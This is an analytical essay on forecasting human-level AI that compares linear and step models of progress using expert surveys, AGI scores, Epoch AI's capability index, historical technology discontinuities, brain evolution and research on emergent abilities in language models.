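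Xu and Shulman use a savings account to explain why experienced researchers would give answers that lead to 10⁷⁶. One dollar growing at 10% a year takes about 241 years to become $10 billion. It reaches $1 billion, a tenth of the goal, after 217 years. A saver who multiplied that time by ten would predict a total of 2,174 years, nine times the true figure, when only 24 years remained. If the saver instead measured progress by counting multiplications by ten, the first tenth would end at $10, after 24 years, and a straight-line extrapolation would give the right answer.

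On this account, a researcher who says "5%" is judging how much of human ability machines have, much as the saver looks at the balance. Most of the perceived progress would then come in the last few orders of magnitude of computing power. Xu and Shulman cite chimpanzees, which have more than a tenth as much brain tissue as humans, though few people would rate them as nine tenths of the way to human ability.

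The objection works only if computing power drives progress. On McCarthy's view that the field lacks ideas, the thousandfold growth was mostly irrelevant, and its continuation over 372 years would imply nothing about what human-level AI needs. Hanson cannot use this defence, because he has written, like Moravec, that the search for better algorithms may itself depend on faster hardware.

### Could the requirement really be that large?

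Hanson could instead accept the conclusion. In some of his writing, he already measures the remaining distance by growth in inputs rather than in years. He counts three centuries as about twenty doublings of the world economy, and says that if the economy started doubling every month, ten of those doublings would take ten months. On this reading, the survey answers are fractions of a logarithmic scale, as in the linear model's usual form, and human-level AI needs an enormous amount of computation.

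This reply makes the result extremely sensitive to the answers. If a thousandfold increase covers 5% of the distance, the other 95% takes nineteen more thousandfold increases, or a factor of 10⁵⁷. If it covers 10%, the rest takes nine more, or a factor of 10²⁷. These factors differ by thirty orders of magnitude, although both percentages are typical answers to Hanson's question and few people could tell a 5% advance from a 10% one.

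Extrapolating from inputs instead of years also means that a forecaster must predict how fast the inputs will grow to get a date. If training compute kept growing at its recent rate of about fivefold a year, 53 orders of magnitude would take 76 years instead of 372, but growth must slow long before then.

### Scoring models against an educated adult

Newer measures use tests instead of the researchers' impressions. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is close to human-level AI. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists derived from a century of intelligence-test results. Each ability counts for 10% of an AI's total score.

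GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. That is 30 points in 29 months, or about 12.5 points a year. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another 41 months, so the line would reach 100% in January 2029.

Two scores always lie on a straight line, so nothing in them shows whether progress is steady. The ten separate scores also suggest that it isn't. The last column extends each ability's own line:

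| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Line reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | Reached |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | Reached |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | 2026 |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% | 2027 |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | 2028 |
| Vision | 0% | 4% | 2029 |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | 2032 |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Never |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4% | 4% | Never |
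| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% | Never |

The sum of the ten separate extrapolations levels off at 77%, because reading, writing and mathematics, which supplied a third of the 30-point gain, are already at their maximum scores, and three other abilities did not improve. The same scores therefore predict that the target will be reached in January 2029 if the forecaster adds them before extrapolating, but never if the forecaster adds them afterwards.

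In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) suggest a third reading, in which a system is arguably only as capable as its weakest ability. By that standard both AI models score zero, because neither could keep learning after its training ended. The score would stay at zero until researchers solved long-term memory and would then jump. The same test results therefore look like the linear model when averaged and like the step model when scored by their minimum.

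Khoja, who also helped write the definition, bases his forecast on the individual gaps rather than the total score. He and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of them. They think only long-term memory needs a breakthrough, about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a public model will score above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. The straight line crosses 95% in August 2028, so the two methods happen to agree. But a model with no long-term memory can score at most 90%, so Khoja's forecast depends on a breakthrough that the line does not represent. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast.

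These scores also allow a rough check on Hanson's method. In 2013 Cardie estimated that language processing had come 20% of the way to human level in twenty years, a pace that would reach human level in 2093. By 2025 GPT-5 had full marks for reading and writing. The test covers only part of the field, and its standard is an educated adult, not an expert. Even so, the extrapolated date was far too late, and Xu and Shulman had predicted an error in that direction.

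The evidence also counts against a requirement as large as 10⁷⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that GPT-5's training compute was 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a thousand times GPT-3's. If each thousandfold increase covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human level, all the progress since GPT-3 should amount to no more than 5 to 10 points. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 alone added 30 points. Researchers in 2012 may have meant something different by "human level", but a different definition seems unlikely to account for dozens of orders of magnitude.

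### A measure with no finish line

The AGI score covers only two models, and it can't show further improvement in an ability that already has full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids both problems by combining results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, linking a model's place on the index to its expected score, and uses the results of models that took several benchmarks to infer how hard each one is. New, harder tests can then measure progress as models approach full marks on the old ones.

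The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. A ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but no value corresponds to human level. The index can still show whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

Progress has sped up. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score among models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score overall has risen by 14 points a year. An earlier analysis, which looked for a single change in pace without separating the two kinds of model, dated the change to April 2024 and put the acceleration at 90%.

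It is unclear how general the change is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures by testing how well each predicted later data. Two separate straight lines did best on the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests, with a jump between the lines and the second two to three times as steep as the first. A single line fitted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, although there was little early data. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so companies can train models by trial and error. Several steadily accelerating curves also fitted well, so two lines may not be the right description.

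The newest scores are higher still. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. The September trend line predicted about 168 for November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. The new model is therefore about five months ahead of the line, but at the top of that range rather than clearly outside it.

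Because 174 is now a known result, it can test the forecasts that earlier stretches of the index would have produced:

| Stretch extrapolated | Points a year | Forecast date for 174 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, March 2023 to February 2024 | 0.3 | About 2167 |
| Models without reasoning, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 2031 |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 | April 2027 |
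| Actual result | | November 2026 |

The first row is an extreme case, because GPT-4 led the index for about a year, longer than any model since, and the uncertainty in each score is far larger than the 0.3-point gain. But a forecaster in early 2024 who extrapolated from the previous year would have been wrong by 140 years. The second row is the more serious failure, because it uses two years of data and ten record-setting models, and its prediction is still more than four years late. Straight lines on this index have predicted progress well except across changes in how companies build models.

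To turn the index into a date for human-level AI, a forecaster needs a threshold from another source, which the AGI score could supply. GPT-4 has an index value of 126 and an AGI score of 27%, while GPT-5 has 150 and 57%. If the relationship is linear, an AGI score of 100% corresponds to an index value of about 184. The trend for reasoning models reaches that value around the start of 2028, and the older trend reaches it in 2032. Counting 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5.2's score gives the summer of 2027.

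The same conversion would give Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 87%. That is close to the maximum for a model without long-term memory, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. Epoch AI's index doesn't measure long-term memory separately, so a model could reach 184 on it and still be unable to remember work it did a week earlier.

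## Do evolution and past technologies give reason to expect a jump?

When companies changed how they built models, straight-line extrapolations of Epoch AI's index were off by years. The step model predicts a much larger break from the trend. Its supporters have long looked for evidence outside AI, mainly in the evolution of the human brain and in technologies such as the nuclear bomb.

### From chimpanzee to human

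A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Humans have built cities and flown to the moon, while chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. Supporters of the step model think this suggests that brains achieve little until they reach roughly human scale, and that a small further increase then brings an enormous gain. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so an AI developer could increase it fourfold in about ten months. If humans' longer childhood counts as extra training and raises the ratio to ten, the increase would take about 17 months.

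Anatomy supports part of this argument, because humans seem to have no special organ for thinking. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports few qualitative differences between human brains and those of other primates, which even have the regions that people need for language. But *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* finds that several frontal, parietal and temporal regions take up the largest share of the brain in humans and the smallest in macaques, with chimpanzees in between.

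It is less clear that a bigger brain makes an animal cleverer. Among primates, overall brain size predicts test performance better than size relative to the body does, according to research cited in *To Merge or not*. But *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* notes that small-brained lemurs have matched larger-brained primates on many physical and social tasks. Across all animals, size alone clearly doesn't determine intelligence, since an elephant's brain weighs 4 to 5 kg and a person's about 1.5 kg. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* attributes the human advantage to the number of neurons and their connections, citing 86 billion neurons in humans and 30 billion in gorillas.

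*Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, a review of impulse control in animals, calls the link between brain size and cognition "highly controversial" after decades of research. In 39 species of carnivore, brain size relative to the body predicted problem-solving success, while in primates absolute brain size was associated with better self-control. *One Biology and the Status of Humans* cites a review of memory experiments that did not find the expected ranking, with monkeys and apes doing no better than other animals. These studies describe differences of degree, so the case for a jump rests on humans alone.

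Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questions whether human evolution shows a jump at all. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he expects gradual progress because it is easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. A slightly worse human-level AI should therefore come first, and it would already change the world a great deal. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, since their brains are somewhat smaller than ours but they have achieved nothing like what humans have. Christiano's answer, quoted by AI researcher Richard Ngo in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to build up a culture. They are well adapted to a different task, and simple changes might make them much better at these.

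Evidence on what selection did favour fits this answer. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* finds that, across 16 primate species, body mass, the distance an animal travels each day and population density best explain brain size. Those are measures of finding food and living in groups. AI developers, by contrast, can train a small system directly for useful work, so a machine with a chimpanzee's computing power may be more useful to an employer than a chimpanzee.

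Ngo objects that if even a simple culture would have helped chimpanzees as they are, it should have evolved in many species. Its absence could mean that culture is of little use until an animal is close to human level in other ways, though nobody has tested this by breeding chimpanzees for culture. If it is true, the jump would come from the nature of the problem, and AI progress might jump too.

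Culture also explains much of the gap that the argument attributes to brains. Young children do little better than chimpanzees on tests of working memory and of understanding simple physical objects, but far better at learning from others. People had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before farming began about 10,000 years ago. Almost all technological progress since the stone axe came after human brains had stopped getting larger.

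Culture does not rule out a sudden arrival, though. Early humans had to build up their knowledge over thousands of generations, while an AI that became able to use human knowledge would already have it available in writing. But language models have trained on that writing from the start, and even small ones learned something from it while larger ones learned more, which counts against a jump. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope rejects the evolutionary analogy altogether. The "sharp left turn" is the prediction that an AI in training will start gaining abilities much faster than the training adds them, as human civilisation advanced much faster than evolution.

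In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) accepts that humans made a leap but doubts that anything could repeat it. Going from no theory of life to evolution by natural selection is a bigger change than any later refinement of biology, and it can happen only once. This is a reason to expect less dramatic change after human-level AI, but it gives little evidence about how suddenly machines will reach that level.

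The argument from brain size also has an economic reply. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that if more hardware brings outsized gains, developers will already be using a great deal of it by the time they approach human level. They would have no reason to leave a cheap fourfold increase until last. A jump would need something, such as a new algorithm, to make extra hardware suddenly more valuable.

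### A missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued for such an algorithm in 2025. He thinks language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human cortex has. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and Byrnes regards it as one general learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. Its design must fit in a genome of some 25,000 genes, which also specify the rest of the body. The design changed little between apes and humans, yet the human version produced farming, science and rockets without further modification.

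Byrnes expects language models never to reach human level, however much computing power they get. He thinks a different kind of AI will, probably in 5 to 25 years. Like McCarthy, he thinks an idea is missing, but he partly specifies what it is. He expects the new kind of AI to need very little hardware, and guesses that it will take less than a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. A thousandth would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $260,000 in 2025, could perform that in 23 days at their peak speed.

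The forecast is unusual because people would see so little beforehand. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. An algorithm like the brain's would have to learn from scratch, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero learned without human examples. Until it could do something that language models can't, it would attract little money or attention. By then, Byrnes argues, most of the work would be over. He puts the remaining research at 0 to 30 person-years and the time from "seemingly irrelevant" to far beyond human ability at no more than two years. That entire advance might even happen in a single training run.

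Byrnes concedes that simple breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for long in fields with a lot of money at stake, but he cites exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. AI Impacts, by contrast, argues that history counts against expecting a jump. People have made many simple inventions, but large jumps are still rare, so anyone who expects one in AI needs a strong reason to think intelligence is simpler than everything else people have invented.

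The genome's small size is weaker evidence of simplicity than it looks, because a short recipe can still be very hard to find, and evolution searched for hundreds of millions of years. The cortex also works with other parts of the brain, which may supply some of what Byrnes attributes to the core. Researchers have proposed dozens of theories of what the cortical layers do. Byrnes sees this as a sign that an important idea remains to be discovered, but it fits equally well with a brain that has many parts and no single key idea.

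Byrnes's claim that imitation limits language models to existing human knowledge has become harder to defend. The programmer Simon Willison reported that in 2026 OpenAI published ten new mathematical proofs that a computer had checked. Each cost less than $2,000 to find at the public price of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The model could not have copied these results from existing knowledge. Byrnes's own test was broader, since he asked whether AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. That is very different from mathematics, where a computer can check each answer. The proofs refute a general ceiling, but they don't show whether language models can do everything people can.

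Only his warning about measurement still holds. If a rival approach goes unnoticed until it beats language models, trends in the best AI systems carry no information about it, and an index of leading models would rise smoothly until the rival was added.

### Ten jumps in 37 trends

Arguments about brains rest on one case. For a larger sample, AI Impacts went through the history of technology. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of chess programs' improvement. Researchers collected suspected jumps, found a measure for each, and calculated how many years early the new record came:

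jump in years = (new record − old record) / earlier yearly pace − years since the old record

Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new record.

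Ten events passed both tests:

| Event | Date | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
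| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Another five events caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 departed from the trend by at least ten years, but the trend was too unclear to conclude much from them.

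Grace warns that much of the data seems somewhat unreliable and that the method involves many judgments, though she expects the broad outline to hold. The results depend most on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and because no full record of ship sizes exists, the researchers compared it with British warships. The ship came 400 years early if warships were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early if their growth was itself accelerating, as the data suggest. The estimate for explosives is even more sensitive to the assumed trend. Their power by weight rose about fourfold in the thousand years before 1945. The atomic bomb came more than 5,000 years early if that power was doubling every 500 years, and about 3 million years early if it was growing linearly.

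The choice of measure can also create a jump. The telegraph of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything over about 1,400 words, and the jump appears only for shorter messages. When the researchers multiplied the amount of information a line could carry by the distance it covered, they found no jump of even ten years in telecommunications since 1840.

Some of the ten jumps were dead ends. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about 1 mile, but it was inaccurate and carried little explosive. Its builders wanted to frighten Parisians, and others may have had no use for such a gun. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Nearly four thousand years passed before anyone built higher than the Egyptian pyramids. In superconductors, however, the jump started a faster trend, with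 the record temperature rising by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

The study included two measures of AI, the chess ratings and the error rate in an image-recognition contest, and neither jumped by ten years' worth of progress. The neural network AlexNet won the image-recognition contest in 2012, setting off the boom in deep learning. The AlexNet finding is weak because there were only two earlier years of contest results to extrapolate from.

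### Flight and missiles

For about eighty years, passenger liners got slightly faster with each generation. Then, in 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best liner. A graph of the fastest Atlantic crossings up to then would not have shown that such a jump was coming.

Aircraft had improved gradually. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which liners averaged by 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little for the study to count as a jump. But the first aircraft flew a few hundred feet, and the crossing takes more than 1,600 miles. Aircraft got faster as their range grew, but the Atlantic record didn't reflect this until they could fly that far. It then rose all at once, reflecting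 sixteen years of gains in speed.

With missiles, the physics made the jump unavoidable once they could cross at all. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and coasts for the rest of the way, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees covers the ground at:

crossing speed = √(g × R / 2)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and R is the distance. For 1,600 miles, or 2.6 million metres, the speed is about 3,600 metres a second, or 7,000 knots. An airliner of 1945 crossed at 288 knots. A slow intercontinental missile was therefore impossible, because a missile had to fly some 24 times as fast as that airliner to arrive at all. The Soviet R-7 of 1957 flew at about 10,000 knots and could carry a weapon from Moscow to New York in 24 minutes, down from about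 14 hours.

Grace notes that someone watching both trends could have predicted this. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft, and the formula gives the speed they needed to reach another continent. A German V-2 climbed to 175 km in 1944. By the same simplified physics, a rocket with that launch speed can travel at most about 350 km along the ground. Crossing the Atlantic required 2.7 times that speed. A forecaster could have tracked progress toward that figure year by year, even though it did not show in the record for delivering weapons across the ocean.

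The step and linear models are both right about these cases, since the record jumped while the quantities behind it rose steadily. A forecaster using the same method for AI has to know which quantity is missing and how much of it is enough. Engineers knew how wide the Atlantic was, but Carlsmith's main estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and computing power may not be the missing quantity.

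### The nuclear exception

No trend in explosives pointed to the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half the power of TNT per kilogram to twice. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram. They drew on the energy that holds the nucleus of an atom together, which is far greater than the energy in chemical bonds, and physicists had only recently discovered how to release it.

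The bomb also had a true threshold. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. Above the critical mass, each split causes more than one further split and the reaction grows explosively. Below that mass, adding material produces no explosion. Computing power works the same way in the step model. By contrast, a missile with half the necessary range was already a weapon.

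Money also contributed to the jump. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale, so there was no long period of small, early attempts. The jump was in explosive power per unit of weight. AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on cost is poor.

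AI shares some of these features. Spending has risen steeply, and researchers do not fully understand why their systems work. But AI companies have sold weaker systems for years, whereas half a critical mass would not have worked as a weaker bomb. The comparison holds only if AI has an equivalent of fission, and Byrnes thinks the cortex contains one.

### Engines and horses

A technology can improve without any jump and still replace its rival abruptly. Andy Jones's figures for chess programs show this pattern, and he found it in engines too. According to Zhao's summary of his essay, in *step changes from steady progress*, engines improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years. Horses were unaffected for the first 120 years, but then 90% of them disappeared within a generation.

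At that pace, engines became about nine times better before they had any effect on horses. Over the thirty years or so in which most horses vanished, engines improved by only about 70%. While an engine costs more than a horse for a given job, making it somewhat cheaper gives the horse's owner no reason to switch, but once the two cost about the same, a small improvement is enough. Zhao describes the result as an S-shaped curve and warns against mistaking its long flat part for a wide safety margin.

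Before a new technology replaces an old one, use of the old one can rise rather than stay flat. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, more than ever before, although railways had taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines drove the factories. Horses still ploughed the fields and carried goods to and from the stations. By 1924 there were fewer than 2 million, a fall of about 40% in 23 years, so replacement took decades even after the internal combustion engine arrived. A forecaster could have seen the fall coming by tracking the cost of engines for ploughing and short journeys, whereas extrapolating the number of horses in 1901 would have led them to predict further growth.

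This pattern does not depend on a threshold in computing power or a missing algorithm. It concerns the last of the three curves, from ability to usefulness, and is compatible with the linear model. A sudden loss of jobs to AI would therefore not show that AI's abilities had jumped.

### How likely is a jump?

In the AI Impacts study, 12 of 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. (The project's main page counts 38 trends, but Grace counts 37.) The average was about 0.001 such jumps per trend per year, or about 1% a decade. Because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to have jumps, AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

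Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to remove that bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind, and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. In 12 of the 50 (24%), the jump looked big. If a third of those would pass the stricter AI Impacts test, 4 in 50 (8%) remain. For a technology that ever jumps, he put the chance at about 1% a year, because the first jump came on average 88 years after the technology began or after 1750, whichever was later. Multiplying the 8% by the 1% again gives roughly 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random.

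The two studies agree on the yearly figure, but neither was designed to determine whether AI will have a jump. Sempere judged most technologies from a quick reading. He then raised his estimate for AI to a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust jump and, if it does have one, a 2% chance of it happening each year. He said he had no principled method for this adjustment. Together, these figures give about a 5.5% chance of such a jump within ten years.

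Counting by years may also be wrong for a field that moves as fast as AI. In the AI Impacts data, 1.4% of new records were large, robust jumps. Ten models without reasoning set records on Epoch AI's index in about two years, or about five a year. At 1.4% per record, the chance of such a jump would be about 7% a year, seventy times the figure from counting by years. That is surely too high, since a field that sets records so often usually sets them in small steps. But the historical data do not show which way of counting to use.

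The definition of a large jump causes a further problem. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret trillion-dollar AI project at a time when the biggest known projects cost about $100 million. The computing power behind leading AI systems was then growing so fast that this 10,000-fold leap in spending amounted to slightly under four years of progress. At today's fivefold annual growth, it would amount to less than six. The study would not have counted it as even a moderate jump, although it could have transformed the world very quickly. A low base rate for century-sized jumps should therefore do little to reassure anyone worried about a five-year jump.

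Another commenter there objected to the whole exercise, arguing that with enough archival work, almost any change looks continuous on some graph, including the Industrial Revolution. In the commenter's view, what matters to governments and companies is whether events move too fast for them to respond. Europeans had improved their ships gradually, for example, but the ships' arrival was sudden for the Aztecs.

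People who expect a jump have a deeper objection, that AI does not belong in the same category as bridges and ships. If someone in 1800 had been told that new physics would one day produce a bomb able to destroy a city, the history of shipbuilding would not have helped them estimate the size of the explosion. General intelligence has already transformed the planet once, in humans, so on this view a forecaster should study how intelligence works and ignore how often telescopes or steam engines caused upheaval.

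The reply is that most new technologies involve nothing like new physics, and that someone who knows little about how a technology works should start from the usual pattern. Details can then change the estimate, as fission decisively did for nuclear weapons. The comparable detail for AI would have to be evidence that the systems themselves gain ability in steps, and the record of language models is now long enough to check for this.

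## Do language models gain abilities suddenly or gradually?

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and researchers call its average prediction error the loss. Under the scaling laws, loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. But scores on individual tasks have often stayed flat over a wide range of training compute and then risen steeply. Those rises are the closest thing to direct evidence for the step model, so it matters whether they come from the models or from the way researchers score them.

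### Jumps from chance level

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of these cases from published results. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, which means that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph, the score stays near chance level, which is what random guessing would earn, and then climbs well above it. Some of the abilities in their list appeared at these points:

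| Ability | Model family | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining from written working in 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Gaining from step-by-step reasoning in maths problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on the MMLU exam | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ |
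| Telling which sense of a word a sentence uses | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The stall in the last row was also misread. GPT-3 did no better than chance on that test even at its largest size, and its developers suspected the design of the network or the way they had trained it. Google's PaLM later passed with about eight times GPT-3's training compute and no major change of design, so GPT-3 had lacked computing power rather than a new idea.

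Even at face value, though, the abilities on the list are too spread out to be one large step. The first and last entries differ by a factor of 28,000 in training compute, which takes more than six years to cover at fivefold growth a year. Moravec's picture of a flood rising over a landscape fits better, with the water reaching each ability at a different level. Wei and colleagues point out that these levels can also move, because a model trained on better data may gain the same ability with less computation.

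### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is almost right. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L digits, its chance of a perfect answer is roughly:

accuracy = pᴸ

A steady rise in p can then produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb. Multiple-choice tests can produce the same pattern, because a model gets no credit for a question until it ranks the correct option first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score can rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase in scale, yet the result of a test that records only whether the score exceeds a cut-off will jump from 0 to 1.

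Three-digit addition shows how much this can explain. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, cites results in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Suppose that every answer has four digits and the model gets each digit right independently. The share of digits it gets right is then the fourth root of its score, or 32%, 53% and 95%. That share rose by about 64 percentage points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models, and by about 37 between the last two. Under that assumption, progress on single digits slowed while the score on whole sums appeared to rise suddenly.

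Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models showed the familiar jump when only perfect answers counted, but the same outputs improved smoothly with size when the researchers counted how many corrections each answer needed. They also wrote more test questions, because a small test can miss a low success rate. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time produces a perfect five-digit answer about once in 400 attempts, so a 100-question test will usually record zero. With enough questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

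Their second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the reported jumps, whereas jumps that came from the models themselves should have appeared under most ways of scoring. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps disappeared when the researchers scored the probability that a model gave to each option. The researchers also created apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any. These networks improved smoothly on single images but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when success meant classifying every image in a set correctly.

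The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wei and colleagues had already measured loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. They did not think this explained why the scores rose when they did, or made it possible to predict the scale at which they would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that language models might still have some truly emergent abilities, and that errors in different parts of an answer are not really independent.

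Berti and colleagues think the reply overreached. They argue that counting corrections is a strange way to grade arithmetic, since a model that gives 2724 for a sum of 9724 has only one digit wrong but misses by 7,000. They add that the logarithmic scale on some of the graphs makes a rise from about 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. They also cite tasks on which scores jumped even with partial credit. One of these, French-to-English translation, is weak evidence because it is scored with BLEU, which is based on matching runs of words and can itself drop to zero when no run of four words matches.

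Their objection about the logarithmic scale concerns a different question from the one Schaeffer and colleagues answered. A score's rise can be predictable from a smooth underlying measure and still be just as large for the person using the model. For example, someone who needs correct sums has little use for a model that gets only half the digits right.

### Jumps that survive a finer score

Several later experiments found jumps that remained under a continuous measure, although the scoring explanation implies that they should vanish. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. They report that performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam stayed near chance until loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. The turning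 point remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Models of different sizes began to improve at about the same loss, so the threshold depended on how well a model had learned to predict text rather than on its size.

In 2025 work summarised by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how well models learned the facts in them. Loss on the biographies changed abruptly with the size of the model and with the share of biographies in the mixture. This result is harder to attribute to scoring, because loss is a continuous measure. It also shows that average loss can change smoothly even when models learn one kind of material abruptly.

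*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and can change the outcome of training. According to Berti and colleagues, the researchers trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on counting and addition, using different seeds. Near the size at which an ability appeared, the runs split into those that learned the task and those that did not, with few in between, even under a continuous score. As networks grew, the proportion that learned the task rose smoothly.

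So an ability can arrive abruptly in each run while its probability rises gradually. Suppose that 30% of runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next. A laboratory that trains one model at each size has a 49% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a threshold, and a 9% chance of seeing the ability disappear. Repeating the runs would show the gradual trend, but Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, so no company will repeat one 200 times. The experiment with language used much smaller models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers reset part of each model and trained it further instead of starting from scratch. The size of the effect in leading models is therefore unknown.

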